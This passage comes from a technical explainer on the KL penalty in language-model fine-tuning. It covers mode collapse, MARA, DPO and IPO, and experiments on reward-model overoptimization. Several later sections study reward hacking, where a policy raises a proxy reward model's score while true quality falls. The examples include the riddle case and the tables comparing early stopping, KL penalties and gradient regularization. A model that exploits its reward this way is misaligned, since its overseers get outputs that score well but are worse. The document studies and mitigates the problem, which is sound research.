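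for some constant c, where f′ is the derivative of f. Two responses with the same reward therefore have the same ratio π/π_ref, so their relative probabilities match the reference model's. Changing f changes how strongly reward gaps affect the target, but it can't make a rare correct answer more common relative to an equally rewarded one.

### Why the gradient is not a forward-KL fit

A forward-KL penalty also doesn't train the policy the way a forward-KL fit would. To fit a fixed distribution h, training minimizes KL(h ‖ π), which is the same as supervised fine-tuning on samples from h. For the penalized objective to produce the same update, h would have to satisfy, up to a scale factor,

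h(y) = β × π_ref(y) + π(y) × (r(y) + c)

with c again a constant. The right side contains π, so h changes whenever the policy does. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed h works unless every response has the same reward. The objective still has a definite optimum, but the textbook account of mass covering doesn't describe the training.

Fitting a model to π* with forward KL would require samples from π*, which are hard to get. Methods that fine-tune a model on its own high-scoring responses come close to this, because those responses roughly approximate such samples. Some reinforcement learning code may also apply a forward-KL penalty by accident because of the estimator it uses.

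### Experiments that favor forward KL

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) judge forward KL more favorably in *The Choice of Divergence*. They report that a model trained with a reverse-KL objective was left with a single style of solution, while a forward-KL objective preserved several. Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on Bird, a set of database queries. Spider is a second set of queries the model didn't train on.

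| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Forward and reverse KL were practically equal on the task the models were trained for, but forward KL did better on other tasks. Pass@16 on Spider fell less with forward KL than with GRPO or reverse KL, and the mathematics average stayed close to its original level. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics, average pass@k rose under every method, from 65.4% before training to 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward KL.

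The forward-KL method changes the direction of the penalty and also applies the penalty and the reward to different prompts. Li and colleagues first set aside the prompts that the model already answers correctly in most attempts. On these, they drop the reward and train the policy on stored correct answers from the original model, which is a form of rehearsal. On the remaining prompts, they use the reward with no penalty. Without a reward term, training on the mastered prompts fits the policy to a fixed distribution, so the proof by GX-Chen and colleagues about the penalized objective doesn't apply.

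Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL. But GRPO has no entropy bonus, so the target they derive for it is a single top-scoring response, and a forward-KL fit to that target would collapse too. Their method weights each response in a sampled group by exp(r/α), with α > 0, and pulls the policy's relative probabilities toward these weights. On a benchmark of hard optimization problems, solution quality rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%. This gain could come from the more varied target rather than the direction of the KL divergence, especially since the final loss is a squared error and not a KL divergence.

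### Collapse along the training path

The optimum and the path to it can affect variety very differently, as a simple experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally, provided the format was correct. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the unmodified runs ended up always giving the same answer. In most of them it was 1, which the original model already favored.

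The target can't explain all of this, though GX-Chen and colleagues treat it as evidence about the target. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the original model's ratio between them. It would produce only 1s if the original model almost always chose 1 among its valid answers. It would never favor 2, so any run that settled on 2 must have failed to reach the target.

The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), claims that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This is true when rewards differ slightly and β is small. If all correct answers receive the same reward, the target distribution over them is exactly as varied as the reference model's, so any further narrowing must have another cause.

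d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this kind of narrowing. Their benchmark contains problems with many correct solutions, such as coloring a graph, and a program identifies which solution a response gives. They calculated the probability that two correct responses to the same problem give different solutions. Because the measure looks only at correct responses, removing errors doesn't count as a loss of variety.

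For Qwen2.5-3B, this probability fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and five types of problem. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and after training with a variant of GRPO it did so for as few as 22. All correct solutions earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor one over another.

d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the fall to a feedback loop. Suppose the policy gives correct answers A and B probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.5. In a simplified model where each answer has its own logit, the policy gradient raises a logit by the answer's probability times its advantage. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, so a step of size 1 raises A's logit by 0.15 and B's by only 0.10. A's lead grows although B is just as good. As B becomes rarer, it appears in fewer samples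 and has less and less influence on the updates.

A forward-KL penalty pushes harder than a reverse-KL penalty to restore an answer that the policy now rarely produces. In the same simplified model with only two answers, suppose B has a probability of 0.3 under the reference model but has fallen to 0.001 under the policy. Forward KL pushes B's logit up by 0.299 × β, compared with only 0.006 × β for reverse KL. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it gives little weight to rare ones. With no reward, both penalties would eventually restore the reference probabilities, but forward KL would do so much faster from this starting point.

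Most of the disagreement between these papers is therefore about the path the policy takes during training. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a forward-KL penalty doesn't guarantee a varied optimum, and in their experiments unmodified training failed with either direction of KL. Li and colleagues show that training on stored responses from the original model helps preserve skills the policy would otherwise stop using, but their experiments don't establish that the direction of the penalty caused this benefit.

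A remedy from d'Aliberti and colleagues supports this reading. They store one example of each correct solution the model discovers and keep training on all of them equally often. Accuracy and variety both improved at three model sizes. This method also amounts to fitting a fixed set of examples, so a solution doesn't disappear just because the policy has stopped sampling it.

They also tested seven commercial and open models without further training. On one set of graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. The cause is unknown because the experiment didn't compare the model with earlier stages of its training.

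### Changing the reward to get a varied target

If the target is too narrow, a developer can redesign it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives all sufficiently good responses the same target probability. The developer sets a threshold for the reward and leaves scores below it unchanged. Among the sampled responses above the threshold, the one that is most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

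r(z) + β × [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

The logarithms cancel the difference between the reference model's probabilities for y and z, so every response above the threshold has the same weight in the target formula, π_ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β).

In the four-response example with β = 0.5 and a threshold of 2, responses 3 and 4 meet the threshold, and response 3 is the anchor. MARA lowers the reward of response 4 from 4 to 3.32. This gives both responses a target probability of 43.1%, compared with 19.2% for response 3 and 74.7% for response 4 under the standard objective. MARA is designed to make these probabilities equal even though response 4 originally scored twice as high.

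In the one-or-two task, MARA worked as intended, and many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often while keeping the correct format. The results with a learned reward model are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts and tested it on creative questions, using a separate reward model to judge quality.

| Model | Quality score | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers out of 10 |
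|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Semantic diversity fell under every method, including MARA. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version of MARA isn't clearly better than ordinary training. The forward-KL version is more promising, with an average of 4.62 distinct answers. But ordinary training had barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so the experiment is a weak test of whether MARA prevents collapse. The clearest gain was in lexical diversity, and the Olmo results show that wording can become more varied while content becomes less varied.

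A test on molecule design had a similar outcome. On one task, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59, a difference within the margin of error.

Equal probability for every string is also a doubtful goal for text because, like preference matching, it favors views that can be worded in many ways. MARA's correction rewards responses for being unlikely under the reference model, so if the reward model overrates strange text, MARA removes part of the protection the KL penalty provided.

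Dierking and colleagues define the target by perspective instead. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training maximizes the usual objective while keeping the policy near those proportions. In theory, this changes the total probability of each perspective but not the relative probabilities of the responses within it. The number of ways to word a perspective then makes no difference, but a second model must classify each response by perspective.

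*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards variety directly. During training, the prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, and a response that passes a quality threshold earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the other roles' responses. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. The variety partly depends on using different roles in the prompt, and the training bonus closely resembles one of the diversity measures in the evaluation. The training objective still included the ordinary reverse-KL penalty, so that penalty doesn't prevent a model from becoming more varied when the reward encourages it.

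## How does the coefficient enter methods that train directly on preference pairs?

Direct alignment methods train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best known is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO's loss includes the coefficient β, but β controls the final policy less tightly than it does in reinforcement learning.

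### From the target distribution to a loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the target distribution, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is too expensive to compute, but it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β ln[π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β ln[π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

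Rafailov and colleagues put the policy being trained in place of π* and fit this expression to the comparisons. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response y_w over the rejected response y_l:

h = ln[π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)] − ln[π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

DPO loss = −ln σ(β × h), averaged over the comparisons

This is the loss for training a reward model, with βh in place of the difference between two scores, so β ln(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward.

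The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, h becomes ln 4, or 1.39. The loss then falls to 0.22 at β = 1 but only to 0.63 at β = 0.1. With a smaller β, the policy must move further from the reference model to reach the same loss.

Each update raises ln π(y_w) and lowers ln π(y_l), weighted by β × σ(−βh). At β = 1, the weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.2 when h is 1.39 and 0.01 when h is 4.6, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

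Writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't limit which preferences the method can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function, up to a constant added for each prompt, corresponds to exactly one policy. The proof requires β to be positive and the reference model to give every response a nonzero probability.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tests DPO on movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. It plots reward against KL divergence from the reference model for DPO runs with β between 0.05 and 5. DPO got a higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same objective here, so the result shows that DPO optimized it better on a simple task.

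### What the equivalence needs

DPO and reward-model training aim at the same policy only under certain conditions. Rafailov and colleagues assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the reward model's loss only needs to have a minimum at finite scores. If it does, the two methods still have the same optimum, and the same error, when people's choices don't follow Bradley–Terry.

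*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) describes training data that satisfy the Bradley–Terry model by construction. A model revises its own responses according to a piece of feedback, such as an instruction not to use emojis in work emails, and the revised response always counts as the winner. If π⁺ is the distribution of revised responses and π⁻ is the distribution of originals, the implied reward is ln(π⁺/π⁻). With π⁻ as the reference model, the target at β = 1 is exactly π⁺.

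Suppose 20% of the original emails and 90% of the revised ones contain no emojis, and that all emails with emojis count as one response and all emails without them as another. The target then produces emoji-free emails 60% of the time at β = 2, 90% at β = 1 and 99.7% at β = 0.5, so a β below 1 exaggerates the feedback by making emojis rarer than they are in the revised emails.

The networks must also be able to represent the right answer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

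| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the target | Equal | DPO is optimal, RLHF may not be |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either may be better |

When the reward model cannot represent the true reward and the policy cannot represent the optimal policy, DPO and training against a reward model perform identically if the two networks can express equivalent sets of rewards and policies. In that case, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training can beat both. With limited data, DPO needs more comparisons than reward-model training to reach the same performance, because it can distort a simple structure in the reward, as the paper demonstrates for a linear model.

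Large language models probably belong in the bottom right cell, where theory predicts no general winner. The remaining condition is that the comparisons cover the responses that matter, which a text dataset of ordinary size can't do.

### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues identify a failure that occurs even with only two responses. If A beats B in every recorded comparison, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. It remains infinite when divided by any positive β, so the target always gives B zero probability. In DPO, the loss −ln σ(βh) keeps falling as h grows and never reaches a minimum.

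This can happen even when people's true preferences aren't unanimous. If they prefer A 80% of the time, A still has a 51% chance of winning three comparisons out of three. With a single comparison per pair, every observed preference is 0% or 100%. A response that has never won likewise gets zero probability, and Azar and colleagues expect this to be common when a dataset covers only a few of the possible responses.

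One experiment used a dataset with three responses, in which *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *a* beat *c*, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose *a*, whatever the coefficient.

A separately trained reward model offers some protection because it tends to underfit such data. Suppose its scores for A and B differ by 3 instead of infinity, and the reference model finds them equally likely. The target then gives A a probability of 95% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5, so a larger β still keeps the target closer to the reference model. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

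In practice, training stops long before h becomes infinite, so β still matters. The loss on a pair falls to 0.01 when h reaches 4.6/β, which is 46 at β = 0.1 and 0.92 at β = 5. For pairs with a constant winner, β affects how far the policy moves before the loss flattens out, but not where unlimited training would end.

### A loss with a fixed margin

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the use of log-odds as rewards. On that scale, raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the win rate itself:

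J(π) = average win rate against responses from μ − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here μ is the distribution that supplied the compared responses. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the target can't multiply the reference odds between two responses by more than e^(1/β).

If A always beats B and μ produces each half the time, A's win rate against μ is 75%, because it ties with itself. B's is 25%. The difference of 0.5 divided by β gives the right value of h, and the loss for a chosen and a rejected response is

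IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Once h exceeds 1/(2β), increasing it further raises the loss, so the gradient pushes the policy back. When people disagree about a pair, some comparisons push h toward 1/(2β) and others toward −1/(2β), so h settles in between.

The table shows both methods' targets for A when A and B are equally likely under the reference model and in the comparison data.

| A's share of wins over B | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 5 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
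|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54.2% | 51.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 99.98% | 88.1% |
| 99% | 71.5% | 52.4% | 99.0% | 62.0% | over 99.99% | 99.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.3% |

IPO treats a 99% preference almost the same as a unanimous one, so it makes little difference if the data omit the few comparisons that the preferred response would have lost. A small β still produces a nearly deterministic policy, but with IPO the developer can prevent this by raising β. The same β has different effects in the two methods. At β = 1, DPO reproduces a 70/30 preference, while IPO moves the policy only to 55/45.

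The IPO target also depends on which other responses were in the comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the target as a function of the preferences, the reference model and the sampling distribution μ. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and both always beat a poor response C. If μ contains only A and B in equal shares, their win rates against responses drawn from μ differ by 0.10. If C makes up 90% of μ, and A and B make up 5% each, the difference shrinks to 0.01. Adding this much of C therefore has the same effect on the choice between A and B as making β ten times larger.

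A fixed margin can also leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO adds its margin to the reference model's log-odds. If the reference model makes the rejected response a million times as likely, perhaps because it is 20 tokens shorter, the margin must exceed 13.8 to reverse the order, but at β = 0.1 it is only 5. Because IPO keeps the policy close to the reference model, even a well-fitted policy may rank many pairs wrongly.

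### Probability can move to unseen responses

Both losses depend on the policy only through h, which compares two recorded responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that controlling this ratio doesn't keep the policy as a whole close to the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 1% each, and training lowers the chosen response to 0.1% and the rejected one to 0.001%. Then h is ln 100, or 4.6, and the DPO loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.01. But the chosen response is now a tenth as likely, and the total probability of all other responses has risen from 98% to 99.9%. The loss is the same whether that extra probability went to good answers or nonsense.

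Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a more extreme example. There are three possible responses, and the dataset compares the first two twice, with each winning once. With a uniform reference model, any policy that makes those two equally likely minimizes the loss. One such policy gives the third response, which is in neither comparison, 99.9% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.09 nats, compared with zero for the uniform policy, but both have the same loss at every β.

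Reinforcement learning would distinguish between them. A policy that often gave the third response would sample it during training and incur a penalty of about 1.1β each time. A separate reward model may also misjudge unseen responses, but the KL penalty then applies to whatever the policy produces, whereas DPO has no second step that could limit the effect of such errors.

IPO has this gap too. Azar and colleagues prove that its optimum is unique only if the comparison data cover every response the reference model can produce, and their appendix gives an example with infinitely many optima when one response is missing.

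Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether training moves probability this way. They trained a small recurrent network to choose among three actions at each step, first on three demonstrations and then on a single preference pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC, a method whose loss is zero once βh reaches 1. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared nowhere in the data, and the pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. DPO's results also varied considerably between repeated runs. Training on a single pair exaggerates the problem, but real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

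In practice, the chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training. This isn't always a fault, because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so these responses resemble its own samples. The average of ln(π/π_ref) over the reference model's samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Any movement away from the reference model therefore makes such responses less likely on average.

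### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct methods have no separate proxy reward whose score could rise while quality falls, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues define overoptimization as a fall in output quality while KL divergence from the reference model grows. The original DPO paper had already reported a slight decline in performance late in training and raised overoptimization as a possible cause.

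One study fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. It then trained each size on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. A smaller β generally led to a larger KL divergence, so each value represented a different KL budget. The win rate was the share of 256 unseen posts for which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

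Under all three losses, win rates first rose with KL divergence and then fell. With large KL budgets, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and their win rates then declined while the divergence kept growing. The smallest model reached much higher divergences and began to deteriorate almost immediately. DPO and SLiC showed similar declines in a second test, with a Gemma 2 model trained on dialogue.

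IPO overoptimized the least, and its largest model did so little or not at all. IPO also ended with lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β, but that comparison favors IPO because its loss sets a finite margin (1/β in this experiment, twice the margin in the original paper) and DPO's loss does not. IPO's small decline in win rate is better evidence in its favor, although the result comes from one task and an AI judge.

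The curve that earlier researchers fitted to reward-model training also fitted these results. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about as well. The fit is therefore stronger evidence for a rise followed by a fall than for one exact formula.

Choosing β from the training statistics is also difficult because, for a given model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ordering preference pairs predicted the win rate, so a developer has to generate responses and judge them. Penalizing length, a feature that DPO is known to exploit, changed the relation between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline.

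### Adjusting the coefficient for each pair

Some researchers let the penalty change during training because preference pairs differ in clarity and difficulty. β-DPO sets β for each batch from the gaps in implicit reward, and TR-DPO periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate β for every pair.

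Their method, ε-DPO, estimates what the policy would look like if β were slightly smaller or larger. Training has moved the model's logits from f_ref to f. Moving them a little further in the same direction, to f + ε(f − f_ref), approximates a policy trained with a smaller β. Moving them back by the same amount approximates a larger β. The method then compares the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one under all three policies:

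- If the log-odds rise steadily as β falls, the pair uses β/(1 + ε).
- If they fall steadily as β falls, the pair uses β/(1 − ε).
- Otherwise β stays the same.

The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. This needs no extra passes through either network, because DPO already computes both sets of logits. Even with an ε of 0.01, 100 steps would take β from 0.1 to 0.037 if every pair led to a smaller β.

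Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO beat β-DPO, TR-DPO and most other direct methods, including IPO, on general chatbot benchmarks. This is evidence that one fixed β is not the best choice, but varying β makes the target harder to state. A different β for each prompt would still define a target distribution, but if two pairs share a prompt and have different coefficients, there may be no single policy that satisfies both. The loss still depends only on recorded responses, so adapting β can slow the movement of probability to unseen responses but can't determine which of them receive it.

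## How much does the penalty limit exploitation of the reward model in experiments?

Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score rises while true quality falls. Measuring it requires a reliable score for quality at many points in many training runs, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. Later experiments on the KL penalty mostly follow their design.

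### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during optimization. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

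One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Scores for a single prompt are this erratic, and a smooth trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

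Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of the design is that it measures the gap between a proxy and its labeler but not any gap between the labeler and what people want.

### The divergence of best-of-n

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model has a simple formula. For a response y, let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. If no single response is likely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of n × uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw, so best-of-n multiplies each response's reference probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor. Under best-of-n, ln u averages −1/n, so

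KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers commonly treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model, is only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1. Long responses usually meet this condition for moderate n, but one-word answers don't.

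The next table compares best-of-4 with the exponential target of the same divergence, for the four responses used in earlier sections.

| Distribution | Response 1 (reward 0) | Response 2 (reward 1) | Response 3 (reward 2) | Response 4 (reward 4) | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60.0% | 25.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-4 | 13.0% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 3.9% | 1.43 | 0.53 |
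| Target, β = 1.09 | 24.2% | 25.1% | 35.1% | 15.6% | 1.58 | 0.53 |

The target has the higher expected reward, as it must at equal divergence. But best-of-n has some protection against a wildly inflated score, because it uses only the ranking of the responses and can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was. If the reward model mistakenly scored response 4 at 40 instead of 4, best-of-4 would still produce it 3.9% of the time, while the target at β = 1.09 would produce almost nothing else.

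The two distributions are still closely related. When every response is individually unlikely, best-of-n is the exponential target for a different reward, ln u, with a coefficient of 1/(n − 1), because the factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to exp((n − 1) × ln u).

### How the gold score rises and falls

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the average gold score:

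best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method, and b also depends on the proxy. The fits use d because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change to the policy.

The best-of-n score is highest at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning score is highest at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak very sensitive to b. Lowering b from a half to a third of a moves the peak from 7.4 to 55 nats and raises the peak score by 81%.

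Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it also fitted a run with n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has less support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be correct for very small d, and the researchers selected it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score with either method.

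The coefficient b fell smoothly as proxies grew larger, and for reinforcement learning a single value of the coefficient a fitted every proxy size. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though the larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better.

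Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to responses unlike the proxy's training data, because random noise in the proxy can't easily explain it. If the gold score were normally distributed and the proxy equaled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score, only more slowly than without the noise.

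### The penalty as early stopping

Nearly all of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same for every coefficient, but a stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. They conclude that the penalty's effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training early.

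At the same divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones. This agrees with the theory of the target distribution, since a penalty should bring the policy closer to the highest reward achievable at a given divergence. But the theory applies to the reward being optimized, which here is the proxy. The extra proxy reward came with no measurable increase in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

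A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful, because a large enough penalty makes the policy settle when it would otherwise keep moving for as long as training continues. But a developer has to choose the coefficient, just as they would have to choose when to stop, and they can't tell from the proxy score alone which choice is right.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. Even in their runs without a penalty, PPO's limit on each update slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers don't know why.

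Lambert takes the opposite view in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, although training may need more steps to reach that divergence. If he is right, the penalty coefficient affects the quality of the policy as well as how far it diverges from the reference model.

### Why divergence is a poor yardstick across methods

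Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Best-of-n therefore looks much more efficient when the gold score is plotted against divergence, but the two methods look similar when it is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning reaches a slightly higher peak.

KL divergence counts every change in the policy's probabilities, including those unrelated to quality. Suppose a policy learns to begin every response with a harmless greeting that the reference model uses 1% of the time, then continues as the reference model would after that greeting. Its divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the same as for best-of-270 sampling. A small, targeted change can also alter behavior greatly while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization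 different methods have applied. Within a single method, KL divergence gave clean and repeatable trends.

The size of the divergence also depends on its direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives n − 1 − ln n as the corresponding bound for best-of-n when the average is taken over the reference model's responses. For n = 1,000, the bound is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 in the usual direction. The usual measure barely reflects the fact that best-of-1,000 almost never produces the responses that the reference model gives most often.

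### Staying in familiar text instead of staying close

If unfamiliar text causes the decline, distance from the starting policy is only a rough guide to where the proxy fails. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with newer models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for the gold scores, proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B as the policy.

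In one experiment, each proxy learned to predict both the reward and the next token in its own training data, which made it possible to flag tokens that the data didn't support. Responses generated during training were then paired with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the new response contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when it contained an unsupported one. Unsupported tokens became more common as ordinary training continued.

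BSPO gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. The policy can then move far from its starting point as long as its text resembles the proxy's training data. With a KL penalty, at each of several coefficients, the gold score rose steadily only near the starting policy, whereas with BSPO it kept rising at larger divergences.

This result is compatible with the early-stopping finding, which compares different strengths of the same penalty. But it shows that the gold score at a given divergence isn't fixed, because another regularizer can improve on it. The proxy score is no better at predicting the gold score. Dai and colleagues also tested a method that holds the proxy score near a chosen limit, and the gold score kept changing after the proxy score had leveled off.

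### A test that contradicts early stopping

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report results that bear on whether the penalty is only a form of early stopping. If it were, an unpenalized run stopped at the right moment would do just as well. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on general instructions, with a learned reward model and a variant of GRPO. They used early stopping for every method, based on the win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the training comparisons and judged the finished models against reference responses.

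| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat early stopping alone by 4 to 9 percentage points at every size. This is hard to explain if the gold score depends only on divergence.

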